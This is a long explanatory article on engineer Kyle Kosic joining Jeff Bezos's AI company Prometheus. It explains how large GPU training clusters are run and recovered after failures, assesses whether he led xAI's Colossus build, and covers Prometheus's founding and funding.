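# Kyle Kosic's move to Prometheus, Jeff Bezos's AI company

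## The hire in brief and what an AI infrastructure engineer does

Kyle Kosic is an engineer who specialises in AI infrastructure, which covers the hardware, networks and software that companies use to train and run AI models, and the work of maintaining them. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kosic had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for Prometheus, an AI company led by Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj. He would work on AI infrastructure there too, according to *Bezos' Project Prometheus hires xAI co-founder from OpenAI*, The Decoder's summary of the story.

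Kosic joined OpenAI in 2021. In 2023 he was one of the 11 people who founded xAI with Elon Musk, which makes the chatbot Grok. He worked there on Colossus, xAI's giant cluster of AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee, and returned to OpenAI in 2024 (Sherwood News, *Bezos poaches xAI cofounder from OpenAI for his Project Prometheus startup*). Amazon founder Jeff Bezos runs Prometheus as co-chief executive with Bajaj, a former Google executive. Lichtenberg (2025) called this Bezos's most significant operational role since he stepped down at Amazon. The company, which had dropped "Project" from its name by June 2026, wants to build AI systems that help engineers with physical products such as engines. It is unrelated to the open-source server-monitoring program Prometheus and to Meta's data center cluster of the same name, the subject of Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026).

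### How thousands of GPUs train one model

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and it is the main chip companies use to train AI models. A training cluster consists of many GPUs on a network fast enough for them to train one model together. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio. It has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings connected by miles of fibre, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million. Meta trained its Muse Wonder models on the first phase of the cluster.

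Training repeats the same step many times. In each step, the GPUs run the model over a new batch of data, measure how wrong its predictions were, work out which way to adjust each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters), and adjust them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that one step takes Meta around 20 seconds on a cluster of about 100,000 GPUs. The infrastructure engineer has to keep this process running for weeks or months.

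The work starts with dividing up the model, because a large one does not fit on a single GPU. The biggest version of Llama 3, which Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), had 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, and each of Meta's GPUs had 80 gigabytes of memory. In one configuration, the engineers split the arithmetic of each layer among 8 GPUs and divided the layers among 16 such groups, so 128 GPUs held one copy of the model. They ran 128 copies on different text, using 16,384 GPUs in all. When Meta moved to much longer inputs, it also split each input among 16 of these 128-GPU sets, so the same GPUs formed 8 groups working on different text instead of 128.

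Engineers have to split the work to suit the wiring between GPUs. GPUs that share a layer exchange data constantly, so Meta kept them inside one eight-GPU server. In the Ohio cluster, 72 GPUs act as a single accelerator, which gives engineers much more room for this kind of sharing. Copies of the model need to synchronize only once per step, so they can sit further apart. On Meta's 100,000-GPU network, a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, so Salpekar and colleagues kept each copy inside one building. Even with careful tuning, Llama 3's GPUs did only 38 to 43 percent of the arithmetic they were theoretically capable of.

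At the end of a step, each copy has calculated from its own text how every parameter should change. The copies must add up these proposed changes, called gradients, so that they all make the same update. Salpekar and colleagues do this in a ring. With N copies, each GPU splits its gradients into N portions and passes one to its right-hand neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum along. After N − 1 passes, every GPU has the finished total for one portion, and another N − 1 passes give every GPU all the totals.

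In ordinary synchronous training, no GPU can start the next step until this exchange is over, so a single slow GPU can hold back thousands of others, as Meta found during its Llama 3 run. Midday heat alone changed that run's throughput by 1 to 2 percent. Because the GPUs all pause and resume together, the site's power draw could also jump instantly by tens of megawatts, a problem for both the electricity grid and the engineers.

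The network is also a weak point. OpenAI and Microsoft run a protocol in their largest training clusters that spreads each transfer over many paths and avoids broken ones. According to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026), the protocol keeps jobs running through many network failures that would previously have interrupted them.

GPUs also stand idle when data arrives late. Meta trained Llama 3 on data from 7,500 storage servers that could together sustain two terabytes a second. Meta (2026) estimates that AI computing performance has since roughly tripled every two years while storage and its connections improved more slowly, and counts storage bottlenecks among the main causes of stalled GPUs. Udinmwen (2026) explains in *Meta slashes AI loading times from hours to minutes after rebuilding storage* that the company now buys more flash drives because idle GPUs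 cost it even more than premium flash does. Meta's researchers also insist that a model train on each batch exactly once, so the system must record how far every GPU has got in the data and resume from that point after a breakdown.

### Finding the broken part

Breakdowns are routine. Hoffman and Smith, who run large GPU fleets for the chipmaker Nvidia, write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026) that with 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01 percent is "a daily guarantee".

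A fault is easy to identify when the failing part reports it. Nvidia's driver software logs a numeric code when a GPU fails, and the operators of the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) rely mainly on those codes. But training can also halt without any alarm. *Mycroft* (2025) treats this as one of the two main kinds of trouble, alongside parts that slow the job without stopping it. A silent halt is hard to trace because one stuck GPU leaves all the others waiting, and a waiting GPU looks much like a broken one.

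Meta's solution is a program that collects traces from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds, maps which GPU is waiting for which, and follows the chain to its end. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 faults, and it correctly identified the faulty server in 97.8 percent of cases. Each test job used only hundreds of GPUs, so this figure doesn't show how accurate the program is on the larger jobs where it matters most.

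Silent data corruption, in which a GPU returns a wrong number without reporting an error, is even worse. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption and similar numerical problems caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, but a single investigation could take several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and the engineers had to trace them back to the machine that held them.

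Much of the repair work is unglamorous. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release*, describes a firmware update that stopped automatically six days into its rollout across a fleet, because too many machines in one zone had rebooted badly. Those machines had hung hours before the reboot, which only exposed the problem. Vashishtha's team changed the safety check to exclude machines that were already unhealthy, and finished the rollout nine days later. Meta lists firmware fixes among the changes that have lengthened the time between interruptions in Ohio.

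### Restarting, and what it costs

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training so that work can resume from it after a failure. In fully synchronous training, every GPU goes back to the last checkpoint, even if only one in 100,000 has failed. The system first finds a replacement machine, which can take five minutes unless spares are ready. The GPUs then reconnect to each other, which took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. They load the checkpoint, and the first training step afterwards can take several minutes instead of 20 seconds. *FFTrainer* (2025) lists much the same delays and adds slow detection of the failure.

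Meta's Llama 3 training run is an older example, but it provides an unusually full count of interruptions. Over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every 3.1 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of them. If the risk per GPU stayed the same, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes.

How often should such a job save its work? Saving costs time, but long gaps between saves mean that more work disappears when something fails. Let S be the time one save takes, M the mean time between failures and T the interval between saves, and suppose that training pauses during a save. Saving then takes up a share S/T of the time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M, so the share lost to repeated work is T/(2M). The sum of the two is smallest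 when they are equal, which gives the formula that John W. Young derived in 1974:

T = √(2 × S × M)

With a one-minute save and a failure every 30 minutes, the best interval between saves is √60, or about 7.7 minutes, and the job loses about 26 percent of its time. With a five-second save, the interval falls to about 2.2 minutes and the loss to about 7.5 percent. Because of the square root, saving twelve times faster reduces the loss only about three and a half times. At Llama 3's actual size, a job with one-minute saves would have lost about 10 percent of its time, so the same equipment and habits waste a much larger share of time as the cluster grows.

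This leaves out restart time, which is probably the larger factor at 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a synchronous job takes up to 10 minutes to recover and that failures occur every 18 minutes, so the job may train for as little as 8 minutes in every 18, or 44 percent of the time.

Their 18 minutes is much shorter than the 30 minutes derived from Llama 3, so it helps to compare the published rates in a common unit, the GPU hour (one GPU running for one hour). The figure for the 32,000-GPU job assumes eight GPUs per server, as in the Llama 3 cluster.

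| Source | Basis | GPU hours per interruption | Gap at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 GPUs | about 51,000 | 30 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Job on about 32,000 GPUs | about 83,000 | 50 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues | Their figure for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 18 minutes |
| Lee and colleagues | Muse Wonder training | about 47,000 | 28 minutes |
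| Lee and colleagues | After later fixes | more than 54,000 | 32 minutes |

The rate of interruptions per GPU-hour changed surprisingly little between Llama 3 and Muse Wonder. The comparison is rough, since the Llama 3 count leaves out planned maintenance and the newer one may not, but adding Llama 3's 47 planned stops only lowers its figure to about 46,000 GPU-hours per interruption. Newer GPUs do far more work in an hour, so Meta now gets more training done between interruptions.

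The two figures from Salpekar and colleagues are inconsistent. Scaled up in proportion, their smaller job would fail every 50 minutes, not every 18. Either the larger cluster broke down more often per GPU, which is plausible for new hardware spread over several buildings, or the 18-minute figure is cautious; the paper calls it an estimate in one place and production data in another. An independent calculation in *MCCL* (2026) gives less than half an hour between failures from network links alone, assuming each link lasts five years on average. Llama 3's links failed far less often than that, since switches and cables caused only 35 of the 419 interruptions. About 30 minutes seems the best single guess, with 18 as a bad case.

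Saving checkpoints faster doesn't shorten the 10 minutes a job spends restarting after each failure, so Meta reduced how much of the job has to restart. In the design that Salpekar and colleagues describe, the cluster runs 10 to 20 copies of the model, each on thousands of GPUs. When a part fails, only its copy goes offline and the others carry on. The repaired copy fetches the current state of the model from a healthy one, contributes zeros to the next exchange of gradients, and is then in sync with the others. This matters because it doesn't need the checkpoint in storage, which the system writes only every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, and the next failure may well come before then.

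On 98,000 GPUs, the method cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time from 44 to 80 percent. The timing comes from one experiment, because runs of that size are too expensive to repeat. The team's evidence that the method does no significant harm to the finished model comes from tests on 256 GPUs, so it may not hold at 98,000.

Lee and colleagues report better figures for Muse Wonder. Its "goodput", the share of capacity that does useful work, was more than 85 percent in the main phase of training and more than 90 percent in the reinforcement learning that followed. If the main phase ran on 100,000 GPUs, an interruption every 28 minutes and a loss of 15 percent would leave about four minutes per interruption for saving, repeating lost work and restarting, which is too short for a full synchronous restart. If Meta one day runs a single job on all million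 GPUs of the finished cluster at the current failure rate, it will be interrupted about every three minutes.

### Why companies compete for people who have done this

An owner of 100,000 GPUs who raises their useful time from 44 to 80 percent gains the equivalent of 36,000 fully used GPUs without buying any. More GPUs may not be available to buy anyway. Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) wrote in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a rating of companies that rent out GPUs, that "GPU supply has gone to zero". That is an exaggeration, but buyers in that market have good reason to get more out of the chips they already have.

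The skill is hard to learn elsewhere because many of the problems, such as the reconnection delay, do not occur on small clusters. Another example is the service through which Meta's copies of a model agree on which of them are healthy. An early version took 9 seconds at the 100,000-GPU scale, and engineers reduced that to 0.7. They found the problem before the real cluster was ready by imitating it on ordinary processors, but they had to know to test for it. Few companies offer this experience. *MCCL* names OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Meta among the labs racing to deploy single clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and Kosic has worked at two of the four.

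The quickest way for a company to build or adapt the software that keeps a training cluster running is to hire someone who has already done it. Individual engineers may still matter less than this section suggests, because Meta has published its designs in detail and a start-up can rent a cluster and leave the provider to deal with failed memory chips. Software also handled nearly all of the Llama 3 interruptions, and people had to step in significantly only three times in 54 days. But somebody had to write that software, and Meta's version depends on Meta's own network, storage and job scheduler, so a company without those needs its own version. Two of the 23 people named on the paper by Salpekar and colleagues list start-ups as their employers.

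Prometheus appears to be hiring on this logic. Jeanfrancois (2026) reports in *xAI Co-Founder Joins Secret Jeff Bezos Project. Here's What We Know* that its hiring targets include large-scale infrastructure specialists as well as engineers and AI researchers. *Jeff Bezos Is Quietly Building an A.I. Dream Team at Project Prometheus* describes Kosic as one of many recruits with that infrastructure specialty.

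## Kosic at OpenAI and xAI, and his part in building Colossus

Kosic probably ran infrastructure at xAI while the company still rented its GPUs, and other people then built Colossus, its cluster in Memphis. Most reports of his move to Prometheus introduced him as the engineer who led the infrastructure of Colossus, but he left xAI in April 2024, and the first rack of servers didn't reach the Memphis building until that summer. The best evidence of his abilities comes from the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

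### From physics to GPT-4

Kosic earned a degree in theoretical and mathematical physics at the University of Alabama in Huntsville in 2015 and spent the next few years working with data. IQ.wiki's *Kyle Kosic* has the fullest list of his jobs, but it is a wiki and its dates probably come from his LinkedIn profile, so the exact months may be wrong. He worked from 2016 to 2018 at IntegriChain, a data company for drug makers, then briefly at the bank Wells Fargo and at Lucena Research, an investment-analytics firm, where he was a quantitative analyst. In 2019 he completed a master's degree in computer science at Georgia Tech and joined OnScale as a software engineer.

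Kosic's first infrastructure job was at OnScale, which sold engineering simulation as an online service. Customers uploaded a design, and OnScale's software calculated how it would behave. He spent two years there working on high-performance computing, which means spreading one large calculation over many machines, and on site reliability, which means writing software that keeps those machines in service. Of the jobs on his record, this one is the closest to Prometheus's subject, the engineering of physical products. News reports of the hire tend to begin with his work at OpenAI and omit OnScale.

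Kosic joined OpenAI in April 2021 as a member of technical staff, a title that covers engineers of very different seniority. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists him as "Uptime and stability lead" among the 18 core contributors to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

Kosic's job was to keep the training run going. OpenAI also listed him among 14 people who worked on distributed training infrastructure, the software that splits a model across many GPUs, and among eight who worked on hardware correctness, which meant making sure the chips calculated properly. He also appears under "training run babysitting", in which people watch a run for weeks and step in when it goes wrong. OpenAI gave two such lists, one for the main model and one for the part that handles images, and Kosic is one of only four people on both. He is also among the 12 people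 credited with the flagship runs of reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model learns from feedback on its answers.

Kosic is not among the ten people OpenAI credited with "compute cluster scaling", or enlarging the cluster itself, for the main model. OpenAI named Christopher Berner as supercomputing lead and Greg Brockman, its president, as infrastructure lead. So Kosic's credited specialty was running training jobs on a cluster that other people had expanded. The Colossus claim doesn't distinguish between the two jobs, but someone can be excellent at one without having done the other.

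These credits are much better evidence than anything in the 2026 coverage, because OpenAI published them itself, soon after the work, and described individual roles in some detail. But OpenAI kept the hardware behind GPT-4 secret, so the report doesn't show how many GPUs Kosic maintained.

### A founding engineer with a rented cluster

Kosic left for xAI in May 2023, after Musk founded the company in March and before it launched publicly in July, which is one reason descriptions of him vary. Mathews (2024), who broke the news of his departure in Fortune magazine's *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left*, called him "a founding engineer" and one of the first 11 employees. The 2026 reports call him a co-founder. Both labels refer to the 11 people who started the company with Musk. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) counts 12 founders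 because it includes Musk. "Co-founder" is a fair description of Kosic if it isn't taken to mean that he shared control of the company.

Mathews also obtained the slides that xAI showed investors while raising money. xAI featured Kosic prominently in them as a founding member of the team, and described him as a full-stack reliability engineer and data scientist who focused on automation, scalability and distributed computing. ("Full-stack" means he worked on every layer of a system, from the machines to the programs people use.) His role at OpenAI was similar. In Mathews's account of the slides, xAI didn't call him the head of a team or connect him with a data center in Memphis. Perhaps xAI wrote the slides before it had a Memphis project to mention, but a company asking investors for billions of dollars had every reason to play up its engineers' achievements.

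In June 2024 xAI was renting about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from Oracle's cloud business, according to the New York Post's *Elon Musk's AI startup plans to build multibillion-dollar supercomputer in Memphis*, which drew on a Bloomberg report. Kosic almost certainly worked on this kind of cluster, although it may have been smaller in April. It was large, roughly the size of the one on which Meta trained Llama 3. Oracle owned the building, the power supply and the chips, and xAI's engineers had to make them useful.

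xAI's job advertisement *Infrastructure Engineer*, from about that time, gives a better idea of what the company meant by "infrastructure". xAI wanted people to operate large GPU clusters, some on its own premises and some with cloud providers, to train models and serve them to users. They would work with Kubernetes, which assigns programs to machines, and Pulumi, which lets engineers specify the servers and networks they need in code. This is software work, and it doesn't require choosing electrical transformers or cooling pipes.

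In the same advertisement, the company offered leadership to employees who "show initiative and consistently deliver excellence", and asked everyone to do hands-on work. It had only about 100 employees in mid-2024, according to an estimate Mathews cited from the data firm PitchBook. Whoever led infrastructure there probably led a handful of people, and perhaps had no formal title for it.

Kosic left xAI in April 2024, according to his LinkedIn profile, which Mathews checked, and rejoined OpenAI in May. OpenAI confirmed his return and declined to comment further. Neither Kosic nor xAI replied to her. He left about a month before xAI announced a $6 billion funding round at a $24 billion valuation, so investors had been shown slides promoting an engineer who was leaving or had already left.

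Some biographies say Kosic left in June, probably because someone mistook the month Mathews published her story for the month he left. The April date is much more reliable because it comes from Kosic's own profile.

### How xAI built the cluster

Musk wanted to train the next version of Grok on 100,000 H100s, about six times as many as xAI rented. He heard that a new data center would take 18 to 24 months to build, so xAI looked for an empty building. It chose a disused factory in South Memphis where Electrolux had made household appliances from 2012 until 2020.

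Forbes described how the deal was made in a July 2024 article, based largely on the account of Ted Townsend, who heads the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that helped negotiate it. By his account, xAI held talks about seven or eight other sites, and Musk took about a week to choose Memphis. The city appealed because it had plentiful electricity and xAI could build there quickly. The two sides finished negotiating in March 2024, and construction started almost immediately. Musk brought people from several of his companies into the talks, and chamber executives toured a Tesla factory in Texas at his invitation.

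Hardly anyone in Memphis knew about the project until June, when officials publicly promised "the world's largest supercomputer", as quoted in *Elon Musk selects Memphis for 'world's largest' supercomputer site* (Morris, 2024). Officials at the city's utility had signed nondisclosure agreements, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2024), and city council members later complained that xAI and its partners had cut them out. Because of this secrecy, the announcement is a poor guide to when the work began, and somebody at xAI was working on the Memphis project while Kosic was still at the company.

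It is unclear how settled the plan was by then. In May, after Kosic had left, Musk told investors that he wanted the supercomputer running by the autumn of 2025 and that xAI was considering building it with Oracle, according to a report by The Information cited by Quartz. In mid-June, *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall*, an article in The Daily Memphian, cited a person familiar with the project who said it might start as early as August 2024, a year ahead of that schedule.

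Dell and Supermicro supplied the servers. Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* describes a tour of the finished halls, but Supermicro sponsored the tour, so the account is not neutral. In the Supermicro part of the cluster, each rack holds eight servers with eight GPUs each, and xAI arranged the racks in groups of eight, or 512 GPUs. At 64 GPUs per rack, the whole cluster needs about 1,560 racks. Packed this tightly, the chips give off too much heat for fans alone. Supermicro's *xAI Colossus* describes the cluster's direct-to-chip liquid cooling, in which coolant runs through metal plates on the processors and carries the heat away.

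For Colossus's network, xAI chose a version of Ethernet that Nvidia had adapted for AI. Ethernet is the standard used in ordinary offices and data centers, while builders of large training clusters had often used InfiniBand, a type of network designed for supercomputers. On ordinary Ethernet, two large transfers can land on the same link and slow each other down while other links are idle. A few of these collisions can hold up an entire training job. In Nvidia's version, the switches steer traffic away from busy links, and the network cards at the receiving end put the data back in order.

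Nvidia (2024) announced that the network ran at 95 percent of its possible data throughput, compared with 60 percent for standard Ethernet, and lost no data to collisions on any of its three tiers of switches. The 95 percent refers to a cluster that was training a model, but Nvidia, which makes the switches, didn't describe the test behind the 60 percent.

Electricity was the hardest part to speed up, despite what had drawn Musk to Memphis. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them could need 70 megawatts. The other server hardware, the network and the cooling brought the expected total to about 150 megawatts. The factory's existing grid connection could supply 8 megawatts, about 5 percent of that.

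xAI filled the gap with gas turbines. It treated them as temporary equipment, which mattered because the county health department regulated such generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. Residents objected to the fumes. Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on supercomputers, points out that the region had already exceeded federal air-quality standards for three years in a row. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company for the area, later approved more than 100 megawatts for the site, as Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* records. That approval came in November 2024. The city's utility was still working on xAI's first request for power when the company announced a further expansion, according to Mathews (2025), in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty*, plans. By April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 turbines,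 which could together produce about 422 megawatts.

Musk posted on 22 July 2024 that xAI had begun training in Memphis. On 2 September he announced that the 100,000-GPU cluster was online and had taken 122 days from start to finish, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*. Nvidia repeated that figure and added that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

Retellings have misstated that second number. Data Center Frontier reported that xAI deployed all 100,000 GPUs in 19 days, but Nvidia gave that figure only for the time from the first rack to the start of training, and a cluster can start training before it is complete. Installing everything in 19 days would have meant placing about 80 racks a day. More likely, xAI began training on part of the cluster in July and added the rest over the next six weeks.

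The expansion to 200,000 GPUs came later. Musk promised it in his September post, and Nvidia said on 28 October that it was still in progress. By June 2025 the site had about 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 of a newer generation. By then xAI had also begun a second site. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* dates its start to 7 March 2025, when the company bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis. It reports about 200 megawatts of cooling there by late August. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers partly through satellite pictures, estimates that Oracle, OpenAI and the data-center builder Crusoe needed 15 months for a comparable amount.

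In May 2026 Anthropic, an xAI competitor that makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to rent all of the original Colossus's capacity from SpaceX. SpaceX had taken over xAI in February.

### Did Kosic lead it?

Kosic's movements and the history of the cluster overlap for a few weeks at most.

| Date | Kosic | Colossus |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Joins xAI | No project yet |
| March 2024 | At xAI | xAI agrees the Memphis deal and starts work on the building |
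| April 2024 | Leaves xAI | Work continues in secret |
| May 2024 | Rejoins OpenAI | Musk presents the plan to investors |
| June 2024 | Fortune reports his exit | Memphis officials announce the project |
| July 2024 | At OpenAI | The first racks arrive and training begins |
| September 2024 | At OpenAI | Musk announces that 100,000 GPUs are online |
| October 2024 | At OpenAI | Expansion to 200,000 GPUs is under way |

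If training began on 22 July, 19 days after the first rack arrived, the rack arrived on 3 July. Kosic had left xAI more than two months earlier, and even if the June date for his departure were right, he would have left before the rack arrived. So he cannot have led the installation of the GPUs, the testing of the network or the first training runs in Memphis. Accounts that credit him with a cluster of 200,000 GPUs are even less accurate, because xAI hadn't finished that expansion six months after he left.

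Kosic's involvement in the preparations is harder to rule out, because the 122-day figure for building Colossus is ambiguous. If the 122 days ended the weekend before Musk's September post, they began around 2 May, after Kosic had left. If they ended when training started on 22 July, they began on 22 March, which fits Townsend's account of a March deal and almost immediate construction. In that case, Kosic could have been at xAI for up to 39 of the 122 days.

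Musk's wording favours the May date, since he gave the figure while announcing that the full cluster was online. But Forbes reported that construction started in March, so work probably began before the official count started. Kosic may well have seen the beginning of the project, whichever way xAI counted.

Kosic may have led the beginning of Colossus. Whoever runs a cluster needs a say in its design, and companies have to order chips and switches long before they install them. Kosic had led uptime and stability for GPT-4's pretraining, so he would have been an obvious person to ask. But the accounts of those weeks feature Musk, people from his other companies and the chamber. Musk himself redirected chip shipments that Tesla was due to receive, and in May he told investors that he would personally make sure the supercomputer was built. If xAI was still considering a partnership with Oracle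 in May, as those investors heard, Kosic left before the company had decided who would build it.

xAI may have used Kosic's software on Colossus in Memphis after he left. Programs that schedule jobs, test machines and restart training after a failure can move from a rented cluster to an owned one with some rewriting. xAI advertised for engineers to run both kinds with the same tools, so something from Kosic's year there probably ended up on Colossus. This is a guess based on how such teams normally work, as xAI hasn't published the history of its code. If correct, it would justify Sherwood News's wording that Kosic "worked on" the data center, but not the claim that he led its infrastructure.

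The most likely explanation is that Kosic led xAI's infrastructure team and left before it built Colossus. Telecomlive's *Jeff Bezos's startup lab hires xAI co-founder who had joined OpenAI* says he led "the infrastructure team behind" the supercomputer before he rejoined OpenAI in 2024. A journalist could write that in good faith about someone who ran the team before it had a supercomputer to build. The Decoder and Jeanfrancois drop the word "team" and say he led the infrastructure itself. All four articles, including the one from Sherwood News, retell a single Financial Times story, so their agreement is not further evidence for it.

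Some independent evidence supports the idea that he led the team. Two months before the Financial Times story, Fortune wrote that Kosic "oversaw infrastructure" at xAI before he left in mid-2024, but it didn't mention Colossus. The sentence is careless, since it counts his exit among five "within the past year alone" although by its own dating he had left well over a year earlier. IQ.wiki also calls him xAI's infrastructure lead, but its account of the Colossus work comes from news coverage. He probably did lead infrastructure at xAI, based on two press descriptions written about two years later and slides from the time that describe the right kind of work but not a leadership position.

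Uday Ruddarraju, xAI's head of infrastructure engineering for just over a year until July 2025, has the best public claim to credit for Colossus. That length of service means he arrived around May or June 2024, just after Kosic left. He held that title while the racks were being installed, and his account is first-hand. In a farewell post that News India Times quotes in *xAI's head of Infrastructure Engineering resigns; joins OpenAI*, he recalled thinking on arrival that his colleagues were "absolutely nuts for thinking we could deploy 100K GPUs in 4 months". He thanked Musk, to whom he had reported directly, and called building Colossus and training Grok 3 highlights of his career. Entrepreneur India's *5 Things to Know About Uday Ruddarraju*, a 2026 profile written after OpenAI had made him chief technology officer for computing, credits him with leading the development of Colossus.

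According to the farewell post, the four-month plan already existed when Ruddarraju arrived, and the people around him believed in it. This counts in Kosic's favour, because the plan was quite possibly drawn up in the weeks when he was still there. But Musk, who is known for setting schedules like this one, could just as easily have drawn it up.

No one with direct knowledge has publicly settled who deserves credit for building Colossus. Nvidia's announcement credits xAI and Nvidia as companies, and quotes by name only Musk and an Nvidia executive. Musk thanked the xAI team, Nvidia and "our many partners/suppliers". Lockwood can't determine even Supermicro's share of the building work from the published statements. By 2025, Brent Mayo, a senior xAI official, was responsible for building out the company's infrastructure and dealt with Memphis on its behalf. He has at least as good a claim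 to credit for the physical site as any software engineer.

xAI also managed its second fast build without Kosic. It started Colossus 2 nearly a year after he left and put up the first 200 megawatts of cooling in about six months, so the company's speed can't have depended on him. Much of what made both projects remarkable was the work of finding buildings, turbines and chillers in a hurry, and there is no sign in his record that he has ever done it. If Bezos and Bajaj want someone to put up a data center in four months, the Colossus credit is a weak reason to choose Kosic. If they want someone to keep a long training run going on machines that Prometheus rents or buys, the GPT-4 credits are a strong one.

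The correction also makes it less certain that he has experience at the largest scale. xAI is one of the few companies to have run 100,000 GPUs as a single cluster, but it did so only after he left. While he was there, the cluster was about a sixth of that size. If Kosic has run training on 100,000 GPUs, where breakdowns are far more frequent, he most likely did so during his second period at OpenAI, which has never said what he worked on then.

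## How Prometheus was formed, funded and staffed before the report

Late in 2024, some months after Kosic returned to OpenAI, Vik Bajaj had dinner near Los Angeles with Anima Anandkumar and her husband, Benedikt Jenik, to discuss working together. Anandkumar is a Caltech professor who had been a scientist at Amazon and a director at Nvidia, and Jenik is an AI infrastructure engineer. Bajaj later discussed a written offer with them to help lead what became Prometheus, but they didn't accept it. The story became public in August 2026, when Reuters published Dastin's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*, which draws on records of the meeting and a copy of the offer letter.

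### The offer to Anandkumar and Jenik

The letter, titled "Project Prometheus", offered the couple a 35 percent stake and a combined salary of $1 million a year, rising to $2 million after three months of work. Anandkumar could be the company's public face, sit on its board and own its scientific vision. Jenik would be a board observer, who normally attends meetings without a vote. The letter also outlined more than $2 billion in "committed rounds" of financing from investors including Bezos, to cover everything through Series B, usually a start-up's second major round of investment.

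Anandkumar and Jenik already had a company, Accelerated Understanding, which builds AI models of physical processes, and they carried on with it alone. Their reasons aren't public, though they may have wanted to keep control of their own work. Anandkumar declined to discuss funding with Reuters, and Prometheus declined to comment. At the $30 billion valuation that the press later reported for Prometheus, a 35 percent stake would have been worth about $10.5 billion on paper, before accounting for shares issued to new investors.

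The offer also shows that Bajaj was courting an AI infrastructure engineer for a senior position more than a year before Kosic joined, so he probably expected large-scale computing to matter from the beginning. But the offer is weak evidence of that, because he wanted Anandkumar as the public face, and Jenik was her husband and co-founder. Bajaj may have had to offer both of them jobs to get either. Dastin doesn't report what work Jenik would have done.

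Bezos was only an investor at this stage. In CNBC's *Prometheus Co-Founders and Co-CEOs Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj Speak* (2026), the transcript of a June television interview, he recalled joining in late 2024 as "a founding investor" and becoming so impressed that he had to get more involved. He later became the company's public face.

### Why sources give different founding dates

Prometheus began at Foresite Labs, an incubator that Bajaj ran. An incubator starts companies in-house and lends them staff and tools until they can operate independently. Most of the companies at Foresite Labs work in medicine. Foresite Labs' *Prometheus Raises $12 Billion at a $41 Billion Valuation* dates the incubation to 2024 and names Arch, a venture capital firm, as a partner. In *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*, the Chinese technology writer 宇航猿 (2026) gives the company's first name as FL2024-008 Inc. "FL" presumably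 stands for Foresite Labs, and the name looks like an entry in a list of projects.

Other accounts, including *Jeff Bezos Is Quietly Building an A.I. Dream Team at Project Prometheus*, date the company's launch to 2025. Some biographies give November 2025, when the public first heard of it, but that can't be right because Prometheus had bought another company that June. The sources fit together if Bajaj started the company in 2024 with Bezos's backing and Bezos became joint chief executive sometime in 2025. The exact date of his appointment isn't public.

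Prometheus had been at work for well over a year when Kosic joined in April 2026, so other people had probably already chosen some of its computing suppliers and software.

### The $6.2 billion round

On 17 November 2025 The New York Times reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that Prometheus had $6.2 billion in funding, partly from Bezos, and that he and Bajaj were running it together. The Times said the company focused on AI for engineering and manufacturing in computers, aerospace and cars. Prometheus made no announcement, but Bajaj's LinkedIn profile confirmed his title, as Lichtenberg (2025) noted in *Jeff Bezos is reportedly becoming a CEO again*.

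Lichtenberg took this to mean that Prometheus would work closely with Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company. But according to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026), the founders said seven months later that the company had no corporate ties to Blue Origin or Amazon, although Bezos called Blue Origin a "case study for a customer".

This single round was about three times as large as all the financing in the letter to Anandkumar and Jenik, and far larger than the rounds of the start-ups closest to Prometheus. *Dream Team* lists AMI Labs, led by the former Meta executive Yann LeCun, and Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, each of which raised about $1 billion in early 2026. Periodic Labs, which applies AI to the physical sciences, had raised $300 million in 2025 from backers including Bezos. Shortly before the Times story, Bezos told a conference in Turin that AI was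 in an "industrial bubble" in which "everything gets funded", good ideas and bad, though he expected useful inventions to survive it.

Bezos's share of the $6.2 billion is unknown. Axios reported that he was the largest backer, and on CNBC he agreed that he had contributed much of the first round. His contribution makes the valuation harder to trust, because a price paid largely by a founder is weaker evidence of a company's worth than one negotiated by outside investors.

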